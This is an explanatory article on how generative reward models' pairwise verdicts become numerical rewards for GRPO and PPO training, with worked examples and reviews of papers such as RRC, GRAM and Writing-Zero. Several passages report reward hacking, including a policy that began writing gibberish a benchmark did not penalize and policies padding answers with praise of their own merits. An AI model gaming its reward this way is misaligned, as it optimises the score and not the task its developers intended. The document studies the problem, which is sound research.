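# Reference-based and ranking-based rewards from generative reward models

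## Why a comparison between two answers is not yet a reward

A generative reward model is a language model that takes a question and two answers and writes a verdict on which answer is better, often after some written reasoning. Training a language model with reinforcement learning requires a separate number for each answer, which the verdict does not provide. Reference-based and ranking-based rewards are two ways of turning such verdicts into numbers. A reference-based reward compares each answer with a reference response and scores it by the outcome. A ranking-based reward compares the answers with one another and scores each by its rank. Both are used mainly in open-ended tasks such as chat or translation, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

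### How a reward changes a language model

The language model in training is the policy. In one training step it receives a prompt, say a user's question, and generates a response by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, so the same prompt can yield a different response each time. A reward model gives the response a number, the reward, and an optimiser then shifts the policy's weights a little, so that responses with good rewards become more probable and responses with bad ones less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the change in the weights θ as a product of two factors, which for a whole response *o* to a prompt *x* looks like this:

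$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable. Ψ is a single number for how good the response was. The weights move along the gradient if Ψ is positive and against it if Ψ is negative. A reward model's assessment of a response, however long its written reasoning, affects the policy only through Ψ.

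Raw rewards make a poor Ψ. If every reward happens to lie between 7 and 9, the update pushes up the bad responses along with the good ones, only slightly less. Training algorithms therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than an average one. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind much early work of this kind, estimates that average with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network. It samples a group of *m* responses to the same prompt and takes the group's own mean as the average. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the advantage of response *i* is

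$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (r_k - \mu)^2$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and *s* its standard deviation. Every token of the response receives the same advantage. The *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 responses per question; Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC* (short for Ranking-based Reward Construction), sampled eight in their main experiments.

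Because the formula compares each reward with the rest of the group, GRPO reinforces a mediocre response if the others are worse and discourages a good one if the others are better. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that a reward model does harm when it puts two responses in the wrong order, because the update then favours the worse one. If all *m* rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

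### Models that score and models that compare

Discriminative reward models produce the number directly. A developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a small linear layer that turns the internal representation of the last token into one score, and trains the result on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which ties the chance that *a* beats *b* to the difference between their scores:

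$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(s_a - s_b), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimises $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Because the loss depends on the difference alone, a score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

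The discriminative model also learns from comparisons, but once trained it takes in one response at a time and returns a number, which the reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), who trained with PPO, object in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that such scores are badly calibrated from one prompt to the next, so the algorithm may give them too much or too little weight. The objection is somewhat weaker under GRPO, because the advantage formula never compares rewards across prompts. *DeepSeekMath* had already remarked that group-relative advantages suit reward models trained on comparisons.

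A generative reward model (the judge) outputs text and has no scoring layer. Developers can train one to output the label of the better response, or prompt an existing language model to do so. One widely copied prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints, tells the judge to compare two assistants' answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then write a short explanation, then give a verdict of A, B or a tie. Writing the explanation first lets the judge work through a calculation or check a claim before deciding, and the extra computation can improve the verdict.

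Researchers distinguish pairwise judging, in which the model sees two responses side by side, from pointwise judging, in which it sees one response alone and gives it a score (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). A generative model can do either. *IRPM* (2026) describes one that writes a critique of a single response and then scores it. Turning comparisons into rewards is a problem mainly because scoring responses one at a time does not work as well as comparing them.

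Generative models mostly judge less accurately when they score each response alone. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a study of judges for several media, they were significantly better at picking the preferred response when they compared the two directly. Yang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro rank alternative translations of the same sentence, once by scoring each translation in isolation and once by reading all the candidates together. Average accuracy over their outside benchmarks was 56% in isolation and 70% together, where random guessing gets 40%. On their hardest set, each group held just two translations, one of them by a human expert, so reading them together amounted to a pairwise comparison. Accuracy there rose from 51% to 89%. The isolated judge often gave the same top score to translations of very different quality, and this measure counts a tie as an error unless the two translations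 really are equal, which presumably explains a good part of the gap. Such ties also matter for GRPO, because the advantages vanish when the scores in a group are identical.

Yang and colleagues also trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The discriminative model averaged 62%, a generative model that scored translations in isolation averaged 49%, and a generative model that read the group together averaged 64%. The isolated scorer learned from labels that Gemini had also produced in isolation, so its training data was worse as well. Still, in these results a generative model that scores responses one by one does much worse than the discriminative model, and written reasoning helps only when the model can compare responses.

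Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that absolute scores are harder to give than comparisons. A judge giving scores must apply the same scale to every prompt and kind of response, including kinds not seen in training, while a judge comparing two texts only has to see which is better. The second text also shows the judge what a good answer could have contained, which it can't learn from a fluent but wrong translation alone.

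Pointwise judging still has the advantage of needing fewer calls to the judge. Scoring *m* responses one at a time takes *m* calls, while comparing every pair takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of 10 responses, which need 45 comparisons, and the 64 responses per group in *DeepSeekMath* would need 2,016. For this reason, *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image and video generation, uses pairwise preferences to help train the reward model but gives the policy pointwise scores. *RewardAnything* and Yang and colleagues instead use a specially trained judge that scores the whole group in one call. An ordinary pairwise judge can neither score a response on its own nor score a whole group at once.

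### From verdicts to numbers

The judge compares two responses, but the algorithm needs a number for each. Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same labelled preferences, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The generative one was clearly better at picking the preferred response on two standard tests. They then used each to train a policy. For the generative model, the reward was the probability it gave to the verdict that a response beats a reference response. Almost none of its advantage in judging carried over to the policy. On AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent, the policies scored 31.4% with the generative reward model and 30.5% with the discriminative one.

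(The better judgement is not a given either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on the usual tests. That is a remark about the field at large, where models differ in size and training data; Wang and colleagues held both constant.)

There are two basic ways to get the number. The reference-based one picks a reference response $o_{\text{ref}}$ for the prompt and takes the judge's probability that the sampled response beats it:

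$$r(x, o_i) = P(o_i \succ o_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The ranking-based one needs no outside response. It counts how many members of the group a response beats, with a positive scaling factor α in front:

$$r_i = \alpha \cdot \#\{\, j \neq i : o_i \succ o_j \,\}$$

The sign # stands for "the number of", here the number of other responses $o_j$ in the group to which the judge prefers $o_i$.

Unlike an answer key, a reference response may be clumsy or plainly wrong, and the policy's response can beat it. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 12, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if not. The key defines success, so no response can do better than match it. Xu and colleagues call their reference response the "ground truth", but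 their formula gives a response identical to it a reward of 0.5, where an answer key would give full marks. A reference response is also unrelated to the "reference model" in many descriptions of GRPO, which is a frozen copy of the policy. Training penalizes the policy for drifting away from that copy.

### What the numbers have to preserve

Wang and colleagues set two requirements for a reward. It must preserve order, meaning that a better response gets a higher reward. It must also be margin-aware, meaning that the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality between the responses. The second requirement is much harder to verify because nobody can observe the "true" quality of a chat response, although one can stipulate it in an invented example.

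Suppose that a policy samples four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with true quality 2, 1, 0 and −1, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with these qualities as scores. The judge then prefers the response in the row to the response in the column with these probabilities:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
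| B | 0.27 | – | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | – | 0.73 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | – |

If the true qualities could serve as rewards, their mean would be 0.5 and their standard deviation √1.25, or about 1.12. The ideal advantages are therefore 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D.

A reward that swaps A and B breaks the first requirement, and the policy learns to favour the second-best response over the best. Breaking only the second requirement can do as much damage. Rewards of 10, 1, 0 and −1 put the responses in the right order, but A's lead is far too large and raises the mean to 2.5. The advantages become 1.71, −0.34, −0.57 and −0.80. B is better than the average response in its group, but its advantage is now negative, so training makes it less probable.

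The rewards need not equal the true qualities, however. Let a second set of rewards be $r_i' = b\,r_i + d$, with *b* positive and both constants the same for the whole group. Then

$$\mu' = b\mu + d$$

$$s' = b\,s$$

$$A_i' = \frac{(b\,r_i + d) - (b\mu + d)}{b\,s} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s} = A_i$$

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards in the group. Rewards of 103, 102, 101 and 100 for A to D would train the policy exactly as well as 2, 1, 0 and −1.

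By this algebra, the factor α in the ranking-based reward should make no difference. Yet when Wang and colleagues varied it, results held steady between 0.05 and 0.5 and gradually got worse above 1. They attribute this to large factors amplifying noise and disrupting the normalisation, which is hard to reconcile with the algebra. A simpler explanation may be that α scales only part of the reward when the policy reasons before it answers. In that case, a response also gets 1 if it follows the required format and 0 if it does not, and α does not multiply this part. With eight responses and α at 0.1, a response can get at most 0.7 from its wins, less than the format reward adds. With α at 10 it can get 70, and the format reward has little effect. The invariance holds only when α scales the total reward. It also depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which some variants of GRPO leave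 out.

That division also amplifies noise when the responses are almost equally good. If the qualities in the example were a hundred times smaller, at 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the ideal advantages would still be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But the judge would prefer A to D with a probability of only 0.51. Its individual verdicts would be close to coin tosses, and GRPO would scale whatever differences they happened to produce to the same size as before.

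## Turning a comparison with a reference into a number

*RRC*, by Wang and colleagues, describes the usual reference-based reward as the baseline for its own method. The policy first writes a reference response to the prompt by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The training program then gives the judge a single input containing an instruction to compare two answers, the prompt, the sampled response (labelled A) and the reference (labelled B). Finally, it uses the probability that the judge gives to the token "A" as its verdict as the reward. All the responses in a group share one reference, so a group of eight needs eight calls to the judge, whereas comparing every pair would need 28.

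The program can read off a probability because a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might output next. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the judge has only the verdicts A and B to choose from, with logits $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, then

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{Z_A}}{e^{Z_A} + e^{Z_B}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(Z_A - Z_B)$$

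This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores, except that the judge reads both responses and produces the difference in one step.

### From grading one solution to comparing two

Using a token's probability as a score comes from work on checking mathematics. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about a single solution, and used the probability of "Yes" as the solution's score. This score reflects the model's confidence, which a bare yes or no would discard. If two solutions both get a "Yes", one with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.98, the second is the safer pick.

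One model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a verifier graded them without a reference solution and chose the highest-scoring one. The scores were not used to train a policy. With a 9-billion-parameter verifier that wrote out its checks before answering, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which shares a first author with *RRC*, applied the idea to pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. Its judge reads a response and a reference and outputs A or B without writing any reasoning first. It does this twice, once with the response first and once with it second, and the reward is the average probability of the label for the response. Xu and colleagues use the same average, but their judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether one response is better than the other.

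*GRAM* also changed how the judge learns, in a way that affects the reward. Let Δ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as Δ grows, so training never stops pushing the judge towards certainty. *GRAM* uses label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong label. With two labels, the loss becomes

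$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) + \varepsilon \Delta$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second charges the judge for a large gap. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-(1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta)) + \varepsilon = 0, \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) = 1 - \varepsilon$$

The paper sets ε to 0.1, so the training loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, even if it has learned every label perfectly. The paper gives better performance on unfamiliar data as the reason for smoothing. Smoothing also reduces the incentive during training to output probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where rewards are hard to tell apart.

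### Probability, bare verdict or grade

A training program can also use the verdict instead of the probability, with 1 for a win over the reference and 0 for a loss. Or it can ask the judge for a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The four invented responses from before, with true qualities 2, 1, 0 and −1, show the difference. Suppose the reference has a quality of 0.5, halfway between B and C, and the judge again follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the grades run from −2 (much worse than the reference) to 2 (much better), and that the judge uses "much" when the qualities differ by more than 1.

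| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal advantage | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Advantage from the probability | 1.32 | 0.51 | −0.51 | −1.32 |
| Bare verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage from the verdict | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grade | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage from the grade | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

The probabilities come close to the ideal advantages. The bare verdicts only sort the group into winners and losers, so A and B get the same advantage, although A is better than B by as much as B is better than C. Grades fall in between. They separate A from B but overrate B somewhat, and two responses with the same grade would tie. A grade is ordinary text, so it also works with a judge whose token probabilities the developer can't see.

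The small error that remains in the probabilities comes from the sigmoid, which flattens out towards 0 and 1. Taking the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would undo this. In this example, the log-odds would be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which give the ideal advantages exactly. However, log-odds have no upper limit. If a judge gave one response a probability of 0.9999, that response would get a reward of 9.2 and dominate its group.

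Xu and colleagues consider the flattening a benefit. When the policy's response already beats the reference easily, the probability is close to 1 and further improvement hardly changes it. This weakens the learning signal from such prompts and gives more weight to prompts on which the two responses are evenly matched. They expect this to make reward hacking (raising the reward without getting better at the task) less likely. Their argument is about PPO, and it doesn't carry over well to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so scales the shrunken differences back up.

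All of this assumes that the judge's probability reflects how much better one answer is, but *RRC* objects that it may reflect the judge's confidence instead. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, a careful judge could correctly be 97% sure that the clean one is better. On the Bradley-Terry scale, though, 97% corresponds to a lead of about 3.5 points, more than the distance from D to A in the example. The Bradley-Terry model ties confidence to distance because it assumes that opinions split when answers are close in quality. That assumption fails here because the two answers are close in quality but everyone would prefer the clean one.

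### What written reasoning does to the probability

A judge that reasons before its verdict usually judges better, but the probability of its verdict token then carries much less information about how sure it was. The judge's input at that point includes its own reasoning, so if the reasoning ends with the claim that response A answers the question more fully, the token "A" is nearly inevitable. The judge may have been unsure at the start, but that uncertainty affected which argument it wrote.

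In symbols, let *s* be the judge's input and *v* the reasoning it samples. The judge's overall probability of preferring A is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$P(\text{A} \mid s) = \sum_v P(v \mid s)\, P(\text{A} \mid s, v)$$

The training program samples one *v* and uses only the last factor, which is close to 0 or 1. Response B in the example should get 0.62. If the judge argues for B 62 times out of 100 and then gives a near-certain verdict, B gets a reward of about 1 in 62% of cases and about 0 otherwise. The average is right, but each individual reward is far from it. C gets about 1 in 38% of cases. With one independent judgement each, B scores higher than C 39% of the time, about the same 47% of the time, and lower 14% of the time. Sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging the probabilities would bring the rewards closer to 0.62 and 0.38, but would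 take more calls.

Near-certain probabilities can also do harm when they are all near 1 or all near 0 within a group. Suppose that all four responses beat the reference and that A to D get 0.999, 0.997, 0.998 and 0.996. With bare verdicts, the rewards would all be 1 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With these probabilities, GRPO computes advantages of 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. These are as large as the ideal advantages, but B and C are swapped because of a difference of 0.001, which may reflect only how firmly the judge worded its last sentence.

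*RRC* measured how often such extreme values occur. It trained a judge on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, and recorded the probability of the positive label after the judge had written its reasoning. Of these probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

However, that judge was pointwise and labelled each response's quality without comparing it with a reference, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the reference-based reward. The mechanism should be the same in a pairwise judge, since its verdict also follows its reasoning. But the proportions could differ, particularly when the reference comes from the policy itself and resembles the response. There are also no matching figures for a judge that doesn't reason, so we can't tell how much of the concentration is due to the reasoning and how much to a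 judge that was already overconfident.

An example in *Generative Verifiers* fits the same explanation. The reasoning verifier normally scores a solution by writing 32 separate checks and averaging the probability of "Yes" over them. One faulty solution to a competition problem received 0.438, which is 14/32 to three decimals. Fourteen near-certain "Yes" answers and 18 near-certain "No" answers would give that average. The match could be a coincidence, and this is again a pointwise case.

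A probability reward can still be useful when the judge reasons. *GRAM-R²* (2025), a successor to *GRAM* with a reasoning judge, defines the reward as the average probability that a response beats the reference, and uses it in PPO. As a check, the policy's responses were also scored by a separate reward model trained on data close to the test set. These scores kept improving during training, which the paper attributes partly to reasoning making the rewards more reliable. More accurate verdicts can evidently make up for some of the lost gradation.

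### Better judges, slightly better policies

The main evidence against the probability reward is that better judges produced a small gain in *RRC*. The full results are more mixed than the AlpacaEval2 comparison alone suggests. The table gives the scores of a policy that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reasoned before answering. AlpacaEval2, ArenaHardV2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

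| Reward model used in training | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| 3B discriminative | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| 3B generative, with reasoning | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| 3B generative, no reasoning | 32.4 | 7.2 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 43.0 |
| 8B discriminative | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
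| 8B generative, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| 8B generative, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |

With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the reasoning judge narrowly beats the discriminative model on all five tests. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 31% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the judge's 0.9-point lead there could easily be chance. With 8-billion-parameter models, the reasoning judge leads by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval2 but falls behind on WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500. The comparison also favors the generative models, because only they were given the written explanations that came with the preference labels.

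A judge without reasoning beats the discriminative model on every test at both sizes, though mostly by a point or two. Against the reasoning judge, the results are mixed. When the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reasoning judge did better on AlpacaEval2 (30.9% against 28.4%) and MATH-500 (48.8% against 45.2%). Near-certain final tokens are therefore probably not the whole problem. Removing the reasoning restores graded probabilities but presumably makes the verdicts worse, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

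In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between comparing and scoring. The benchmarks used to test judges may also explain part of it. A benchmark pair usually has one response that people could identify as better. During training, the judge compares a sampled response with the same policy's greedy response, and the two may differ very little. A judge can therefore be much better at comparing benchmark pairs without being much better at comparing training pairs.

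*RRC* also cites *GRAM* as an earlier case in which generative models ranked much better but brought only marginal gains in training. The figures in *GRAM* only partly support this. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the strongest discriminative model trained on the paper's data picked the preferred response 77.4% of the time, an ordinary generative model 80.0%, and the full *GRAM* judge 85.1%. The starting policy won 4.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval2. PPO raised this to 5.3% with the discriminative model, 6.8% with the ordinary generative model, and 12.6% with *GRAM*. The ordinary generative model's lead over the discriminative one is small, at 1.5 points. But the *GRAM* judge used the same preference data, and the policy trained with it won more than twice as often as the one trained with the discriminative model.

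The effect of label smoothing is a clue to why. Adding it to the ordinary generative model raised RewardBench accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.7%, but raised the policy's win rate from 6.8% to 8.8%. We would expect this if training depends on the size of the probabilities as well as on the verdicts. However, a two-point difference in one run is weak evidence.

*GRAM* also suggests that a reward for how much a response improves on a reference may be more useful to PPO than a reward for quality as such. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of a better judge, because the generative models all had a reference and the discriminative one had none. The paper also reports that with the other reward models, the policy's reward kept rising while an independent measure of quality began to fall early in training, whereas with *GRAM* both rose.

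### An example that fits only in part

*RRC* cites *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) as an example of earlier work on reference-based rewards. In that paper, a language model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. Its weights never change. The paper calls this in-context reinforcement learning, because any improvement must come from the prompt.

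One of their tasks does use a reference. GPT-4.1 is asked to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a prescribed sentence. GPT-4.1 with a different prompt then compares the passage's coherence with that of a "Base Answer" and outputs a whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 means significantly less coherent, 5 equally coherent and 10 significantly more coherent. The program reads this number from the judge's text and uses it as the reward, without using token probabilities.

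The base answer for all 100 writing problems is the same paragraph about a quiet dawn, with a robin, dew on the grass and a cup of coffee. The judge can use it as a fixed standard for coherence, but because it isn't an attempt at the model's task, it doesn't show what a good solution would contain.

The other tasks use different sources of reward. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 rates after each step whether 24 is still reachable. ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, has a built-in score. For competition mathematics, Song and colleagues use a model from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) that checks an answer against a known correct one, and the model's confidence is the reward. This is a probability reward that uses an answer key instead of a reference response. In the last experiment, the model guesses a paper's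 abstract from its title, and the reward measures the overlap with the real abstract.

The description in *RRC* therefore fits the writing task and none of the others. Even there, the paper doesn't examine the construction. Its ablations remove the rewards, shorten the model's memory or change the instructions, but they don't change the base answer. The writing results do show that a coarse grade can be useful. After 50 attempts, the model's passages won 93.8% of comparisons with the best of 50 independent attempts as chosen by the same reward. With only ten possible scores, many of those 50 attempts must have tied, and the reward couldn't distinguish between those that shared the top score. A model that reads its earlier attempts can work with such ties because it also has the texts, whereas GRPO uses only the scores. *GRAM* and the work of Xu and colleagues are better examples of reference-based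 rewards that change a policy's weights.

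## Choosing the reference response

A reference-based reward depends on both the policy's response and a reference response that the developer chooses. The reference can be the policy's own greedy answer, another response from the same group, a strong answer prepared before training, or a sample from a frozen model. These options differ in the resources needed to produce them, in how hard they are to beat, and in whether that difficulty changes as the policy improves.

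### A reference that is too strong or too weak

Suppose the four responses from the running example, with qualities 2, 1, 0 and −1, are each compared with a reference of quality 4, and the judge prefers the reference every time. If the reward is the verdict alone, all four responses get 0, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A very weak reference has the same effect, because all four responses beat it. This is called saturation: nearly all responses get the same reward.

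If the reward is the judge's probability, the four rewards still differ a little, and GRPO scales those differences back up to the usual size:

| Quality of the reference | | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (too weak) | Probability | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| | Advantage | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.01 | −1.63 |
| 0.5 (well matched) | Probability | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| | Advantage | 1.32 | 0.51 | −0.51 | −1.32 |
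| 4 (too strong) | Probability | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| | Advantage | 1.63 | −0.01 | −0.68 | −0.94 |

Against the strong reference, only A gets a positive advantage. B gets almost none, even though it is better than the average response in its group. Against the weak reference, training mostly penalizes D and has little effect on C.

The policy could probably still learn from such advantages if the judge's probabilities were exact. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 with the well-matched reference and only 0.04 with the strong one, so GRPO multiplies every difference, including the judge's errors, by about 4 with the well-matched reference and 23 with the strong one. If the judge overrates C by 0.05, C's advantage with the well-matched reference goes from −0.51 to −0.36, and the order of the responses stays the same. With the strong reference, C's advantage rises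 to 0.19 and B's falls to −0.32, so the policy learns to favour C even though B is better.

*Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, A's advantage would be 0.07 with the strong reference and 0.32 with the well-matched one. A saturated group and the judge's errors in it would have little influence on the policy.

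A judge that reasons before its verdict makes saturation worse in another way. Suppose its verdicts are near-certain and favour the four responses with the probabilities in the last rows of the table. All four responses then lose in 82% of groups. In most of the other groups, exactly one response wins, and it gets an advantage of 1.73 while the other three get −0.58. In more than a third of these single-winner groups, the winner is not A.

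### The policy's own greedy answer

The greedy reference in the *RRC* baseline requires one extra generation per prompt, so a group of eight needs nine responses. The program can't generate the reference in advance because the policy changes at every step.

The reference improves along with the policy, so it stays fairly close in quality to the responses it is compared with. Greedy decoding avoids the unlucky word choices that sampling sometimes makes, so the reference may be somewhat better than a typical sample. The reward measures whether a response is better than what the policy would write by default. The average reward can stay near 0.5 however good the policy becomes, so it can't be used to track progress.

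An even contest can still be uninformative if the policy's answers become near copies of one another during training.

### Another response from the group

Taking the reference from the group avoids generating an extra response. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Writing-Zero* to train models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They call their algorithm Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO).

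For each prompt, the program picks one response from the group at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares the group's responses with it and writes two scores between 0 and 10, $S_i$ for the response and $S_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the number of votes is the number of times the judge repeats the comparison. BRPO uses this reward directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. Jia and colleagues justify this by saying that the advantage has an expected value of zero. Two responses from the same policy are indeed equally likely to win, if one of them always does. But the formula counts a tie as a loss, and with several votes a response has to win all of them. Read literally, it also gives the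 reference itself −1, however good it is, since it can't beat itself. All of this pulls the average below zero.

Even if the average reward over many groups were zero, the average in a single group could be far from zero. If the program picks A as the reference in the running example, every response gets −1 and training discourages all four. If it picks D, then A, B and C all get 1. BRPO therefore drops a prompt from the batch when the absolute value of its group's mean reward exceeds 0.6. In a group of 16, this keeps prompts on which 4 to 12 responses beat the reference.

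The filter could waste a lot of computation. If the judge ranked the responses perfectly consistently, a random reference would be equally likely to hold any of the 16 ranks. Seven of those ranks would fail the test, counting the reference's own −1, so the program would discard 44% of its prompts after generating and judging the responses. A less consistent judge would trigger the filter less often because its verdicts are closer to random.

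If we averaged each response's reward over every other response as the reference, A would get 1, B 1/3, C −1/3 and D −1. These rewards are evenly spaced, like the true qualities. One random reference gives only a rough estimate of these averages, but it keeps the number of judge calls proportional to the group size, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out.

The judge in *Writing-Zero* started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction training. Before scoring two texts, it writes criteria for the task and a critique. Jia and colleagues selected about 10,000 preference pairs on writing from a set of 200,000. They first fine-tuned the judge on 1,000 critiques by Claude-3.5-Sonnet that agreed with the human preference, then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding it for scoring the preferred text higher. Their program discarded pairs that the judge always got right or always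 got wrong, and they had to stop early because these made up over 95% of the data.

The resulting judge was not very accurate. On the paper's own test of creative writing, it picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a discriminative model trained on all 200,000 pairs.

Jia and colleagues used this judge to train two policies. Writing-Zero started from Qwen3-32B-Base, and Writing-R1 from an in-house model that had already been fine-tuned. For comparison, they also trained both starting models using the discriminative reward model and GRPO. WritingBench is a public test scored out of 10. The in-house test has 211 prompts, and its scores come from a separate reward model trained on human preferences for those prompts.

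| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| with discriminative model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| with pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| with discriminative model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| with pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

BRPO wins both comparisons on the in-house test and loses both on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues attribute the WritingBench score of 8.87 to reward hacking. The policy with that score had begun to write gibberish early in training, and WritingBench apparently did not penalize the gibberish. This is a good reason to distrust the score, but they report no such collapse in the fine-tuned model, where BRPO also loses on WritingBench.

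Human readers compared Writing-R1 with its discriminative counterpart on 166 prompts. They preferred Writing-R1 on 28 and the other model on 18, and called 120 equal. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Writing-R1 beat the fine-tuned model it started from by a much clearer margin, 47 to 13.

The main evidence that the method resists reward hacking is that gibberish and how much the policies padded their texts. Writing-Zero's responses had an average length of 1,292, of which 58 was unnecessary explanation of their own merits. With the discriminative model, the figures were 1,872 and 417. Writing-Zero padded less, but the random reference may not be the reason. The two setups also differed in the reward model, its training data, the formula for the advantage and the use of a filter. A judge that writes a critique first might penalise padding whichever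 reference it was given. Testing the effect of the reference would require another run with the same judge and a different source of references.

In *RRC*, more accurate judges hardly improved the policy. Here, a less accurate judge even produced the better policy on one test.

### A strong answer written in advance

If the reference is prepared before training, computing the reward requires only looking it up and running the judge. Because the reference never changes, it is hardest to beat at the start and becomes easier to beat as the policy improves, though the policy may never begin to win. The average reward is the policy's win rate against this fixed reference, so it tracks progress until it gets close to 1.

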